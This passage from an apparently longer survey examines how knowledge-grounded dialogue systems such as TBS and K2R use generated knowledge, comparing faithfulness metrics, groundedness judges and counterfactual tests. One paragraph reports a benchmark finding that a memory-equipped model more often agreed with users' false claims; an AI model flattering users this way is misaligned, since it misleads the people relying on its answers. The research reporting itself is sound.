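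One test of K2R used Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries with short answers from Wikipedia. The generated answer appeared in 76.0% of K2R's replies and the correct answer in 39.0%. The question-answering system alone gave the correct answer 46.7% of the time, so some of its correct answers did not appear in the replies.

To fix this, Adolphs and colleagues changed how K2R picks its reply. The response model uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable versions of a reply as it writes. They increased the number of versions from 3 to 30 and added a filter that returns the first version containing the generated answer, if there is one. The generated answer then appeared in 96.8% of replies. The correct answer appeared in 46.3%, almost as often as with the question-answering system alone.

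The filter helps the answer reach the user, but it makes 96.8% a poor measure of how the response model uses knowledge. The system searches a longer list of replies and returns a different one, while the model's parameters and the probability it gives each reply stay the same.

A little arithmetic shows how much a search like this can do. Suppose each candidate has only a 5% chance of containing the answer, for reasons that have nothing to do with the knowledge. If the candidates were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 contains it would be

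1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Candidates from beam search are usually near copies of each other, so a longer list has less effect than it would if they differed more. But a filter can make the answer appear in most replies even if the model rarely mentions it. K2R already mentioned the answer in 76.0% of replies before filtering, so its high rate doesn't come mainly from the filter, which accounts for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

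The filtered system as a whole depends on the generated answer, since a different answer would make the filter choose a different reply. But the filter matches words after the model has finished writing, so this dependence doesn't show that the model used the answer when it wrote the reply.

K2R's replies contained the generated phrase even more often in the fantasy game LIGHT, at more than 99% without any filter. This is unsurprising because K2R's training knowledge for LIGHT consisted of phrases from the human replies.

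A less prominent result from the same experiment is better evidence that the knowledge matters. Adolphs and colleagues also tested K2R on conversations that end with a factual question about the game. The correct answer appeared in 38.1% of replies when the knowledge model had trained only on ordinary game dialogue, and in 91.0% when it had also trained on such questions. In both cases, the response model had trained only on the game dialogue and repeated the generated phrase about 99% of the time. Better knowledge therefore led to correct answers more often, as we would expect if the replies depend on it.

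### Support and entailment

A reply can share words with the knowledge and still say something the knowledge doesn't justify. Researchers who study hallucination therefore check whether the knowledge *supports* the reply, usually by testing for entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines a reply as faithful if at least some part of the knowledge entails it, so even a harmless reply can't be faithful if it draws on no knowledge.

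This is a strict standard for conversation, and people often fail it. Dziri and colleagues had workers check the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia against the sentences that their writers had marked, and only 20.9% were faithful. In one conversation, the knowledge is that a surfer rides on the forward or deep face of a moving wave. The person replies that they "absolutely love to surf" and that riding on the forward face of a moving wave is exhilarating. They obviously used the sentence, since they copied part of its wording. But nothing in it supports the claim that they love to surf, so the reply counts as a hallucination.

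People mix facts with opinions and stories about themselves, and models trained on their conversations learn to do the same. A low support score may therefore mean that a model didn't use its knowledge, or that it used the knowledge and added something the knowledge doesn't support.

The most direct automatic check uses a natural language inference model, a network trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The knowledge is the first sentence and the reply is the second. The model gives the whole reply a single label, which is awkward when the reply combines a fact with a question and small talk.

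Honovich and colleagues' method, Q², checks the reply in smaller pieces. For example, the reply might be "coffee is very acidic" when the knowledge describes coffee as only slightly acidic. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee". A question-generation model then writes a question whose answer is "coffee", such as "What is very acidic?" A question-answering model looks for the answer in the knowledge. It finds none, because the knowledge doesn't describe anything as very acidic, so the question scores 0.

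If the knowledge contains an answer, Q² compares it with the phrase from the reply. Identical answers score 1. For the rest, an inference model tests whether the answer from the knowledge entails the one from the reply, so that "Los Angeles" can match "LA". Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and neutral cases receive the token F1 of the two answers. The final score is the average over all questions.

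This can catch errors that word overlap misses. For example, the knowledge describes the giant panda as a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", and a dialogue model replies that pandas are reliant on vulnerable species. Q² generates the question "What are they reliant on?", and the answer is "vulnerable species" in the reply but "conservation" in the knowledge. The researchers tested Q² on 600 replies they had selected and labelled by hand, half consistent with the knowledge and half inconsistent. Q² distinguished the two with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the inference model alone.

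Small talk can lower a reply's Q² score, though, even when the reply uses its knowledge correctly. One reply calls purple "my favorite color" and correctly repeats from the knowledge that it lies between red and blue. Q² drops questions that contain words like "my", but it keeps "What is purple?" The answer from the reply is "my favorite color", which doesn't match the knowledge, so the score falls. In a random sample of replies, about 20% produced no valid question, and Q² had to fall back on the inference model.

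Honovich and colleagues also compared Q² with human ratings of whether replies used their knowledge, for 260 replies from another collection, Topical-Chat. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. This was higher than for the other automatic scores they compared but still only moderate, which is direct evidence that a support score can't replace a judgment of use.

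Another approach is to train a classifier, or critic. Dziri and colleagues had workers rewrite the unfaithful replies in Wizard of Wikipedia so that the knowledge supported them. They then trained their critic, FaithCritic, with the rewritten replies as positive examples and the originals as negative ones.

### How well the scores match human labels

To test how good such scores are, researchers need many replies with human labels. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built the BEGIN benchmark for this in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. They trained four dialogue models on three collections of conversations and gathered about 12,000 of the models' replies. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully attributable (the knowledge supports all of it), not attributable, or generic. It would be unfair to treat a generic reply such as "Hello there!" like a false statement.

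BEGIN found that automatic scores depend heavily on copying. On every similarity score that Dziri and colleagues tested, unsupported replies that copied phrases from the knowledge averaged higher than supported replies that paraphrased it. The scores also did worse with longer knowledge. The knowledge averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia but 271 in Topical-Chat, where supported and unsupported replies scored nearly the same.

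In *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared several scores, including their own, PMI-Faith, on 11,059 BEGIN replies. Annotators had labelled 23.3% of these replies fully attributable. The researchers counted those as positive and the rest as negative, and chose a cut-off for each score on separate data.

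| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 | Replies labelled as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.401 | 0.785 | 0.531 | 46% |
| FaithCritic | 0.684 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 17% |
| Q² | 0.517 | 0.744 | 0.610 | 34% |
| PMI-Faith | 0.607 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 31% |

F1 has the same formula as before, but here it measures how well a score identifies supported replies. Precision is the share of replies labelled as supported by the score that people also labelled that way, and recall is the share of all supported replies that the score identifies. Labelling every reply as supported would give an F1 of 0.38, so 0.531 for word overlap is a modest improvement.

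The last column is calculated from the others. Multiplying recall by the human figure of 23.3% gives the share of all replies that a score correctly labels as supported, and dividing this by precision gives the total share it labels as supported. Word overlap labels 46% of replies as supported, about twice the human figure, so it would overstate how often a dialogue model's replies have support. PMI-Faith would also overstate the rate, by about a third, while FaithCritic would understate it.

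FaithCritic's average obscures a large difference between datasets. Its F1 was 0.794 on Wizard of Wikipedia, the source of its training data, but only 0.039 on Topical-Chat. PMI-Faith scored 0.771 and 0.584 on the same datasets. The best critic for one set of conversations can therefore be almost useless for another.

### Groundedness judges in 2025 and 2026

These results are from 2023 and came from small models. The standard test is now LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 statements from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems reached an average balanced accuracy of about 79.5% in November 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. PMI-Faith's results on BEGIN convert to a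 balanced accuracy of about 83%, but the datasets are too different for a comparison. LLM-AggreFact contains material such as news summaries and long answers to questions, but no knowledge-grounded chat.

The top systems' scores also varied widely across the 11 datasets, with around 90% on REVEAL and around 60% on ExpertQA. Systems with similar averages can make different mistakes too. Two of the three models in Hobbs and Hinson's checker, when used alone, accepted about 89% of supported statements but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. If half of a dialogue model's replies were supported, a checker with those error rates would count 61% as supported.

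When several strong systems all score no higher than about 60% on one dataset, errors in the labels may be part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including those in LLM-AggreFact. They found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. ExpertQA was among the worst. Of the 50 ExpertQA statements in their sample labelled "not attributable", only 29 remained in that category after they corrected mistakes and removed ambiguous cases. Cleaning the data also moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second place to fifth among nine models.

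Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much background knowledge a checker may assume. In one, a model treats "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club, which is reasonable, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might say that the document doesn't support it. Speakers often leave out such facts, and TBS is meant to supply them. People could therefore disagree about support in dialogue even if they read carefully.

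Results on real conversations are less encouraging than those on documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models, mostly small by current standards, on finding hallucinations in genuine chats between people and AI systems, and found their performance unsatisfactory. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had language models label individual sentences of summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the human annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

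Having several copies of a judge discuss a case doesn't necessarily help. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested such debates on six benchmarks and warns that "a fluent rationale does not establish that the cited evidence entails a claim." Copies of one model are likely to find the same unsupported inference plausible. It seems safer to check a judge against human judgments before relying on it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled outputs to tune its judge's prompt and another 108 to test it. It also compared five versions of current models before choosing one.

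Better judges would make support scores more accurate, but even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't show whether the model would have written the same reply without the knowledge.

### PMI-Faith, step by step

PMI-Faith comes closer to this problem because it compares the reply's probability with and without the knowledge. It builds on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Nandwani and colleagues apply it to a reply r and a document d, given the dialogue history h:

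PMI-Faith = log [ P(r, d | h) / (P(r | h) × P(d | h)) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the document and the reply together. By the product rule, it equals P(r | d, h) × P(d | h). The factor P(d | h) then cancels, which leaves

PMI-Faith = log P(r | d, h) − log P(r | h)

The score is positive if the document makes the reply more probable, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the reply less probable.

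Take the man who needs flowers for his wife, with "rose is a type of flower" as the document and a suggestion of red roses as the reply. Suppose that a language model gives the word "roses" a probability of 0.1 without the document and 0.4 with it, and that the other words are equally probable either way. A reply's probability is a product over its tokens, so everything except "roses" cancels:

log 0.4 − log 0.1 ≈ −0.92 + 2.30 = 1.39

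The logarithms are natural, and the probabilities are made up. If the reply suggested tulips instead, and the document lowered the probability of "tulips" from 0.1 to 0.02, the score would be −1.61.

Now suppose that "roses" already had a probability of 0.38 without the document, because people who ask about flowers often hear about roses. The score would drop to about 0.05, even though the reply and the document are unchanged. Word overlap would be the same in both cases. PMI-Faith subtracts what the dialogue history already makes likely, so it partly supplies the comparison missing from the TBS study.

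This also makes it a slightly strange measure of support. A reply can follow perfectly from the document and still score near zero because it was predictable without the document. This evidently didn't happen often enough on BEGIN to spoil the results, perhaps because its knowledge is specific facts about topics such as films and musicians. It would happen much more often with knowledge like "job is related to work".

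Removing the conversation history lowered PMI-Faith's F1 from 0.697 to 0.643. In one example, someone asks about the genre of the film *Home Alone* and the reply refers to the film only as "it". Q² generates the question "What is it called?" and gets "comedy" from the reply and "home alone" from the document, so it wrongly marks the reply as unsupported. PMI-Faith judges the reply correctly because its calculation includes the earlier question.

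### Whose probabilities?

PMI-Faith measures the association between a document and a reply, as estimated by BLOOM-560m, a small public language model. Nandwani and colleagues describe it as capturing the document's influence on the reply, but the replies were written by other models, including GPT-2 and T5. In the example, BLOOM might assign "roses" four times as much probability with the document as without it, even though the model that suggested roses would have done so either way.

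Another of their results fits this reading. They calculated the probabilities with eight different language models, of up to 7 billion parameters, and F1 varied by only 0.02. A measure of support should be stable in this way because it should depend only on the texts, whereas a measure of what happened inside one particular model ought to change when the probabilities come from another.

The formula would mean something different with the probabilities of the model that replied. If M is that model, H the history, I the knowledge it generated and R its reply, the score becomes

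log P_M(R | H, I) − log P_M(R | H)

A positive score would now mean that the knowledge made this reply more probable for the model that gave it, which is *dependence* as defined earlier. The history is the same in both terms, so it can't be a common cause that explains the difference. Computing the score requires the model's probabilities, which are easy to get from open models like the one behind TBS but often impossible to get from commercial ones.

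The second term is hard to obtain because TBS and K2R were trained to reply with knowledge in their input. Deleting that knowledge gives them an unfamiliar input, which might in itself make the reply less probable. One solution is to use the sum given at the beginning, in which P(R | H) is an average over all the knowledge the model might have written. Researchers could sample, say, 50 pieces of knowledge for the same history and average the reply's probability after each. If the reply had a probability of 0.002 after the sentence about roses and 0.0005 on average, the score would again be 1.39, but this time it would apply to the model that produced the reply.

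This fails if the model nearly always generates the same knowledge. All 50 samples might be about roses, and the score would be close to zero even if a sentence about tulips would have changed the reply completely. In that case, researchers have to write the alternatives themselves.

K2R's results include a comparison of this kind, on the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The response model's perplexity was 17.9 with K2R's own knowledge and 8.1 with the correct knowledge, which means each token of the human reply was on average about 2.2 times as probable with the correct knowledge. The model, the histories and the replies were the same in both cases, so the response model's probabilities clearly depend on the knowledge it receives. But people wrote these replies, so the comparison doesn't measure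 how much K2R's own replies would have changed.

Two other methods use the replying model's probabilities, but to build better systems rather than to test them. *Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses them during training to choose among candidate sentences of knowledge, favouring the one that makes the human reply most probable. With five candidates instead of one, the system picked the reference sentence slightly less often (36.2% against 37.0%) but scored higher on a question-answering check of faithfulness (49.2 against 40.4), so choosing the right knowledge and using it well are evidently separate skills.

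Nandwani and colleagues also use their formula to generate replies. Their PMI-Decode method picks each token by a weighted mix of its ordinary probability and the amount by which the document raises that probability. Human judges found its replies more faithful, though a little less grammatical. With equal weights and no restriction to probable tokens, an automatic checker found grammatical errors in 54.8% of replies, compared with 7.4% for ordinary decoding. Like K2R's filter, PMI-Decode raises the score by selecting for it, but it does so while the model is writing the reply, so the knowledge affects which words come next.

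## When using the knowledge is appropriate

All of these measures count using knowledge in a reply's favor, so a reply that includes a pointless statement can score as highly as one that includes a helpful fact. Whether a reply uses its knowledge well depends on four separate questions: whether the knowledge is true, whether it is relevant to the conversation, whether the reply uses it, and whether the reply should have used it.

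A reply doesn't always need to use the knowledge generated for it. If the man's wife can't stand roses, the reply should leave out "rose is a type of flower", even though it is still true and relevant. TBS's reply about the unfaithful wife was no worse for ignoring "young is a man".

### Sense, relevance and use in the TBS study

Zhou and colleagues asked annotators whether TBS's statements made sense and were relevant, as well as whether they were used. Their form gives a link between buying and money as an example of sense, and one between buying and the sky as nonsense. If someone has just got a raise, "raise is related to job" is relevant and "raise is related to child" is not. Annotators judged about 86% of the statements sensible and about 86% relevant. The 44% of statements that weren't in ConceptNet did about as well as the rest, so TBS can evidently produce sensible statements that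 it didn't copy from the database.

The standards are not very demanding, since "job is related to work" meets both in any conversation about a job. But generated facts can't be expected to always make sense, because even existing ConceptNet facts don't. Two comparison models picked facts from ConceptNet instead of generating their own, and annotators thought only 78% of one model's facts and 92% of the other's made sense.

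With 86% sensible, 86% relevant and 77% used, it is tempting to conclude that most replies use good knowledge. The separate rates don't establish this. Suppose that they all describe the same 100 statements. Then 14 statements don't make sense, 14 are irrelevant and 23 are unused. If no statement has more than one of these faults, 51 statements have a fault and only 49 are sensible, relevant and used. If the faults overlap as much as possible, the 23 unused statements include all the bad ones, and the other 77 are fine. So the joint rate could be anywhere in this range:

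0.86 + 0.86 + 0.77 − 2 = 0.49 ≤ joint rate ≤ 0.77

If the three properties were independent, it would be 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.77, or about 57%.

At the top of the range, 77%, TBS uses only good statements, which is what we would want. At the bottom, 49%, it uses all 28 bad statements, more than a third of everything it uses, and ignores only good ones. The lower end is unlikely, because a statement that makes no sense will often seem irrelevant too. All three questions were on one form, so Zhou and colleagues could presumably have calculated the joint rate from the answers, but they report only the separate rates.

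The joint rate still wouldn't show whether the replies should have used the knowledge. The form has no question about that.

### Knowledge used badly

When the hunter described movement in the woods, TBS generated "move is related to change" and replied "Did you change your mind?" Another model in the study retrieved the same statement for the person who was moving out of state, where it fits because moving house is a change. For the hunter, "move" has a different sense and its connection with change is irrelevant. TBS still put the word "change" in its reply, in an idiom unrelated to movement. An annotator could easily accept the statement as relevant because the hunter talked about something moving, and then accept the reply as using it.

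The reply to the performer goes wrong after the knowledge is generated. The knowledge, "Happy is related to special", is reasonable and relevant to someone thanking an audience for a very special performance. The reply starts well with a remark on how happy the performer is, but the next remark, about how nice it is to see a happy couple, doesn't fit the situation because there is no couple.

"Change your mind" and "happy couple" are both stock phrases, which may be a result of how TBS was trained. It learned from hard-matched data to include a word from the knowledge in its reply, and a common phrase is the easiest place to put one.

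K2R can use knowledge in a reply even when it doesn't suit the setting. In the fantasy game, Adolphs and colleagues replaced "the view", K2R's knowledge for the farmer's reply, with "truck", and the farmer complained that his truck wasn't running. When they replaced it with "Facebook", he hoped to sell his crops on Facebook. They present these replies as a strength because the model blends in such unlikely material smoothly. The replies are fluent, but players would presumably prefer that a farmer in a fantasy world not mention Facebook.

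Knowledge can also be true and on topic but useless. In a conversation about the work of two psychologists, K2R generates a general definition of psychology. People also choose odd knowledge. When someone in Wizard of Wikipedia imagined the blue skies on a train journey, their partner picked a sentence about *Blue Skies*, a musical from 1946.

Some knowledge only repeats the conversation. In *ConvoSense*, Finch and Choi (2024) had annotators rate inferences about dialogues separately for whether they were reasonable and whether they added anything new. In one example, a speaker says they don't know what to study, and the human-written inference is that they don't know which subject to study. In Cicero, a collection of human-written inferences, 88% were reasonable but only 70% were new. GPT-3.5's inferences for the same dialogues scored 93% and 80%. The TBS form had no question about novelty,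 and many of the "related to" statements would probably have scored badly on it.

### Adjusting K2R's reliance on its knowledge

K2R's confidence score, from 0 to 10, adjusts how much the replies rely on the generated knowledge. Adolphs and colleagues tried four scores on Wizard of Wikipedia, using the same knowledge model each time.

| Confidence score | Overlap with K2R's knowledge | Overlap with the human's chosen knowledge | Overlap with the human reply | Perplexity |
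|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 64.2 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 27.2 | 22.2 | 14.3 |

The overlaps are F1 scores. The first, Predicted Knowledge F1, rises from 37.9 to 66.8, so the control clearly works. Perplexity also rises, from 13.6 to 14.3, so the model gets slightly worse at predicting what people said. A model that relies heavily on its knowledge gives most of the probability to words from that knowledge, which raises perplexity when the human reply was about something else. K2R without the confidence score, trained only on correct knowledge, has both the highest overlap (76.4) and the highest perplexity (17.9).

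Most of the benefit comes from the step from 0 to 2. After that, the replies contain more and more of K2R's own knowledge but don't become any more like the human replies. (These last differences are tiny, so the safest reading is that the extra use makes no difference.)

When the knowledge is correct, relying on it more improves the results. Overlap with the human reply rises from 26.5 at a score of 0 to 37.7 at a score of 10, and perplexity falls from 9.2 to 8.2. The best score therefore depends on how good the knowledge is. That varies from one reply to the next, but Adolphs and colleagues used the same score for a whole test set.

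At a score of 0, K2R has a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 14.7 for the plain model without any knowledge, so it must be making considerable use of the correct knowledge. This is surprising, because a score of 0 in training meant that the knowledge was almost always wrong. Perhaps, because the wrong knowledge in training was random and usually off topic, the model learned to reject whatever didn't fit the conversation and use whatever did. That would be little help against K2R's own mistakes, which tend to be on topic and plausible.

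### Accurate but less engaging

Adolphs and colleagues also asked expert annotators to rate replies to 100 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. The replies came from the standard K2R, a plain model, and a retrieval model that searches Wikipedia and writes its reply in one step.

| Model | Consistent | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Hallucinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 65% | 52% | 32% | 64% |
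| Retrieval model | 81% | 66% | 94% | 16% |
| K2R | 80% | 53% | 92% | 7% |

K2R hallucinated less than half as often as the retrieval model, but annotators found it no more engaging than the model given no knowledge. These results fit the concern of Liu, Patwary and colleagues that replies containing too much knowledge would be dull. A reply that restates one Wikipedia sentence is unlikely to be either wrong or interesting. The gaps between K2R and the retrieval model may not be exact, because with only 100 turns they are about the size of their margins of error (9 points for hallucination and 13 for engagingness).

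The ratings cover only the standard version of K2R, so we don't know whether a lower confidence score would make it more engaging.

People seem to welcome the knowledge more when they have asked for it. Someone who asks when the Cowboys last won a playoff game wants the year, but someone who has just got a puppy may not want a fact about sled dogs. For the Google queries, Adolphs and colleagues placed each question at the end of a conversation and asked crowdworkers which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The crowdworkers chose K2R over the retrieval model in 71.8% of comparisons. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the raters and the wording were different and K2R used a question-answering system as its knowledge model.

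### Choosing one inference out of ten

Finch and Choi tried having the system choose which knowledge to use in each reply. A trained model first generates ten inferences about the conversation, each of a different type, such as the cause of what someone just said, how they feel, what kind of person they are or what might happen next. GPT-3.5 then selects the one that would make the best reply. The researchers use a separate prompt to instruct GPT-3.5 to write a reply that includes this inference.

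Finch and Choi compared this with a version in which GPT-3.5 receives all ten inferences and writes the reply immediately. They instructed the model to ignore irrelevant or unlikely ones, so it still has to choose which to use, but it does so while writing. They also tested plain GPT-3.5 and an earlier system called Doctor, which generates a short chain of inferences and gives them to GPT-3.5.

The test used 100 short dialogues about everyday situations, and three workers judged each pair of replies. The table gives the percentage who preferred the system named first.

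| Comparison | Natural | Engaging | Specific | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selected inference vs. all ten | 55.3 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| One selected inference vs. plain GPT-3.5 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| All ten inferences vs. plain GPT-3.5 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 vs. Doctor | 72.0 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 55.3% for naturalness. Ten inferences were better than none, and one selected inference was better still.

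After pilot studies, for which they give no figures, Finch and Choi decided to have GPT-3.5 select only one inference. When it selected more, the replies often became long-winded and unfocused because they contained too many unrelated ideas. This seems very plausible, since most people wouldn't want to hear ten inferences at once, even if all of them were true.

The main comparison changes more than the selection step, though. The version with one inference got ten examples of replies built on the same type of inference, while the version with all ten got one example of each type. Its prompt also instructed GPT-3.5 to answer the other person's questions before adding anything, which the other prompt did not. Some of the 63.7% may come from these differences.

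Doctor's defeat shows that added inferences can do harm. In one test dialogue, someone had thrown a guest, Jan, out of the house for bothering the dog. Doctor inferred that the listener thought this was childish and might want to express disapproval. GPT-3.5 then replied, "That's not a good reason to kick someone out." The reply follows from the inference, but it would have been better to ignore the inference. The system with one selected inference chose the idea that the speaker wanted peace and quiet at home, and it replied with sympathy and a question about the dog. Part of Doctor's loss may be due to its prompt, since Finch and Choi's plain prompt also beat the plain prompt from the Doctor study, with 61.3% of preferences for overall quality.

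The versions with one inference and with all ten start from the same set, so better knowledge can't explain the difference between them. But the judges saw only the dialogue and the two replies, so their preferences may not reflect whether a reply used the knowledge. Someone might have preferred the reply about Jan because it asked how the dog was doing, which has nothing to do with the inference about peace and quiet. When the judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned support, interest, specificity, empathy and naturalness, and a reply can have all of these without using any particular inference.

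People can also prefer a reply less when it uses more of the knowledge. The long-winded replies in the pilot studies were worse because they used more of the inferences. A simple count of used inferences would have ranked them above the replies that Finch and Choi chose.

### When added knowledge helps or harms

Irrelevant knowledge does little damage if the model ignores it. *Knoll* (2025), which describes a system for adding outside knowledge to language models, reports a test with irrelevant material in the prompt. Annotators chose the reply written with this material 54.8% of the time, with a margin of error of 7.9 points, so they had no clear preference. A measure of knowledge use would give those replies a low score, even though the model was right to ignore the material. Relevant knowledge didn't always help either. In one case, it led the model to give advice on applications when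 the user wanted internship recommendations.

Facts about the user are harder to ignore. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them when they reply. Its 1,700 questions are designed to lead an assistant to use those facts when it shouldn't. With memory, average scores fell by between 26% and 61%, depending on the model and the memory system.

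That comparison is slightly unfair because an assistant without memory can't bring up facts it doesn't have. Other parts of the test are more informative. When users made false factual claims related to their interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting them without memory and no more than 44 with it. Having more information about the user apparently made the model more likely to agree.

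Some of the questions in *OP-Bench* resemble the user's interests without being about them. The memories retrieved for these questions are so similar to them in meaning that they would probably pass an automatic relevance check, but the reply should leave them out. Filtering or condensing the memories before the reply only partly reduced their overuse. The methods that reduced overuse most, by up to 20%, often made the assistants worse at recalling facts they needed.

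*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by whether the user would almost never, might, or would inevitably recall them when making a given request, which is more useful than labeling them relevant or irrelevant. A user's taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may matter when they order dinner. Being vegetarian should always affect the order. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds privacy as a reason to leave something out, with the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in facial surgery.

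Reasoning before a reply raises the same problem. Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025), in *SI-Bench*, used 312 real conversations from a Chinese social app, each ending in an awkward message such as a hint, a rejection or a test of commitment. Eight models replied to each one directly and also after a written analysis. The analysis covered the other person's motives and feelings, then the model's own intention and strategy. Three annotators compared the replies without knowing which was which. For every model, the reply written after the analysis won less than half the time, from 31% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 49% for GPT-4o. (Oddly, three of the models, including GPT-4o, got higher average scores for the replies that followed an analysis, so the harm may be less general than the win rates suggest.)

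The models did use their analyses. The replies they wrote after an analysis were closer to it in meaning than their direct replies were. The direct replies show how much similarity the conversation produces by itself, a comparison the TBS study lacked. But the replies that used the analysis were often worse. In one case, the analysis recommended shifting the topic, and the model then changed the subject abruptly. Its direct reply had moved gently from negotiating a phone call to keeping the other person company.

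The effect also depended on what the analysis contained. Huang and colleagues removed one part of the analysis at a time for four of the models. Removing the strategy lowered reply scores for all four. Removing the other person's motivation raised Doubao-1.5-Pro's score from 4.32 to 5.91 out of 10 but lowered Qwen-2.5-Max's from 5.23 to 3.41. Even the human expert who wrote replies for comparison scored slightly lower after writing out an analysis (6.13 against 6.40), though this was only one person.

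Studies of role-play disagree about whether reasoning helps. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models on six benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower performance on four and raise it on two. One explanation the paper gives is that reasoning makes replies structured and formal, when a character should sound vivid. But in *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025), models did better on every role-playing task with written thoughts for the character, and better thoughts brought larger gains. Perhaps thoughts in a character's voice harm the style less than analysis does.

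The benefit also depends on which quality a study measures. According to *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), turning on reasoning in Gemma 4 models greatly improved how well they tracked unstated intentions in long conversations. It hardly changed how good the conversation seemed, and it slightly reduced empathy in the smaller model. *RLVER* (2025), which trained models for emotional support, instead found that models with reasoning were better at empathy and insight, while those without it were better at suggesting practical steps.

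If knowledge helps in some conversations and harms others, a model should ideally generate it only when it helps. TBS always generates some, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. Hard matching had found a fact for only about a third of the training examples, so even by that loose standard most replies didn't need one. *TIME* (2026) describes dialogue models trained to reason only when the context requires it, at any point in the reply. So far the training covers only cues about time, such as a long gap between messages, and it isn't yet clear whether models can learn to recognise other occasions for reasoning in the same way.

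## Changing the knowledge and observing the reply

The most direct way to test whether a reply depends on the generated knowledge is to change that knowledge, keep the dialogue history the same and see whether the reply changes. Because the history is fixed, it can't account for any difference.

Suppose that I is the original knowledge and I′ is the altered version. The probability of a reply R depends on the change if

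P(R | H, I) ≠ P(R | H, I′)

and log P(R | H, I) − log P(R | H, I′) measures by how much. This is like the earlier comparison with and without knowledge, except that the second term now contains a specific alternative.

Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities have to compare the replies themselves, which is harder because of chance. TBS gave two different replies about the new job after exactly the same knowledge. If someone had altered the knowledge between the two runs, the second reply would have looked like the result. It is safer to sample many replies on each side and compare how often they have some feature:

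effect = share mentioning roses after I − share mentioning roses after I′

If 60 of 100 replies mention roses after the statement about roses, and 15 of 100 do after a statement about tulips, the effect is 45 percentage points.

This average doesn't show what one particular reply would have been. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation via Perspective Transition for Open-Domain Dialogues* (2022) treats that as a separate question. Its causal model has a dialogue history, a "reply perspective", a response and some unobserved influences on the response. The method changes the perspective but keeps the history and the unobserved influences fixed. For TBS, the unobserved influences would be the random numbers used to select each word, and a careful test could reuse them.

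### Four kinds of change

Researchers can alter the knowledge in several ways, which differ in what they keep constant. The examples here start from "rose is a type of flower".

| Change | New knowledge | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | (none) | Only the history |
| Random replacement | "dog is related to bone" | The format |
| Edit of meaning | "tulip is a type of flower" | The format, the topic and most of the words |
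| Scrambling | "flower a type rose is of" | The words, but not their order |

Removing the generated knowledge, which seems the most natural test, takes away the fact about roses and also leaves the model with an unfamiliar input. In the TBS study, Zhou and colleagues describe a training format that allows empty knowledge, but the finished model always writes some.

Random replacement swaps the knowledge for another statement, so a different reply can't be due to missing text. But it changes the topic, wording and relevance of the knowledge at once, so any of these could be responsible if the reply gets worse.

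Editing the statement's meaning is more precise because it lets researchers predict what the new reply should be. A model that follows its knowledge should suggest tulips after the edit. If it still suggests roses, this particular fact evidently mattered little, even if removing the whole statement would have changed the reply.

Scrambling the word order of the knowledge tests whether the reply depends on what the statement means or only on the words in it. If the model suggests roses as often after "flower a type rose is of" as after "rose is a type of flower", the word "rose" was probably enough.

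### Random knowledge in TBS

Zhou and colleagues tried random replacement on TBS. They gave the model the original history with knowledge taken at random from another dialogue ("noisy knowledge"), and compared its replies with those it gave after generating its own knowledge. The noisy knowledge caused a statistically significant drop in response quality on four dimensions.

This is better evidence that the knowledge affects the reply than the 77% figure is, because the model and the conversations were the same in both conditions. If TBS had not used the knowledge, its replies after random knowledge would have been about as good as the others.

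But the experiment measured reply quality, which can fall for different reasons. Suppose the man who needs flowers gets a reply based on "dog is related to bone". The reply might be a question about whether his wife has a dog, which uses the new knowledge. Or the odd statement might disrupt the model's output, leading to a reply like "I'm not sure what you mean", which mentions neither dogs nor bones. Annotators would presumably mark both replies down, so we can't infer from the size of the drop how often TBS uses the content of its knowledge.

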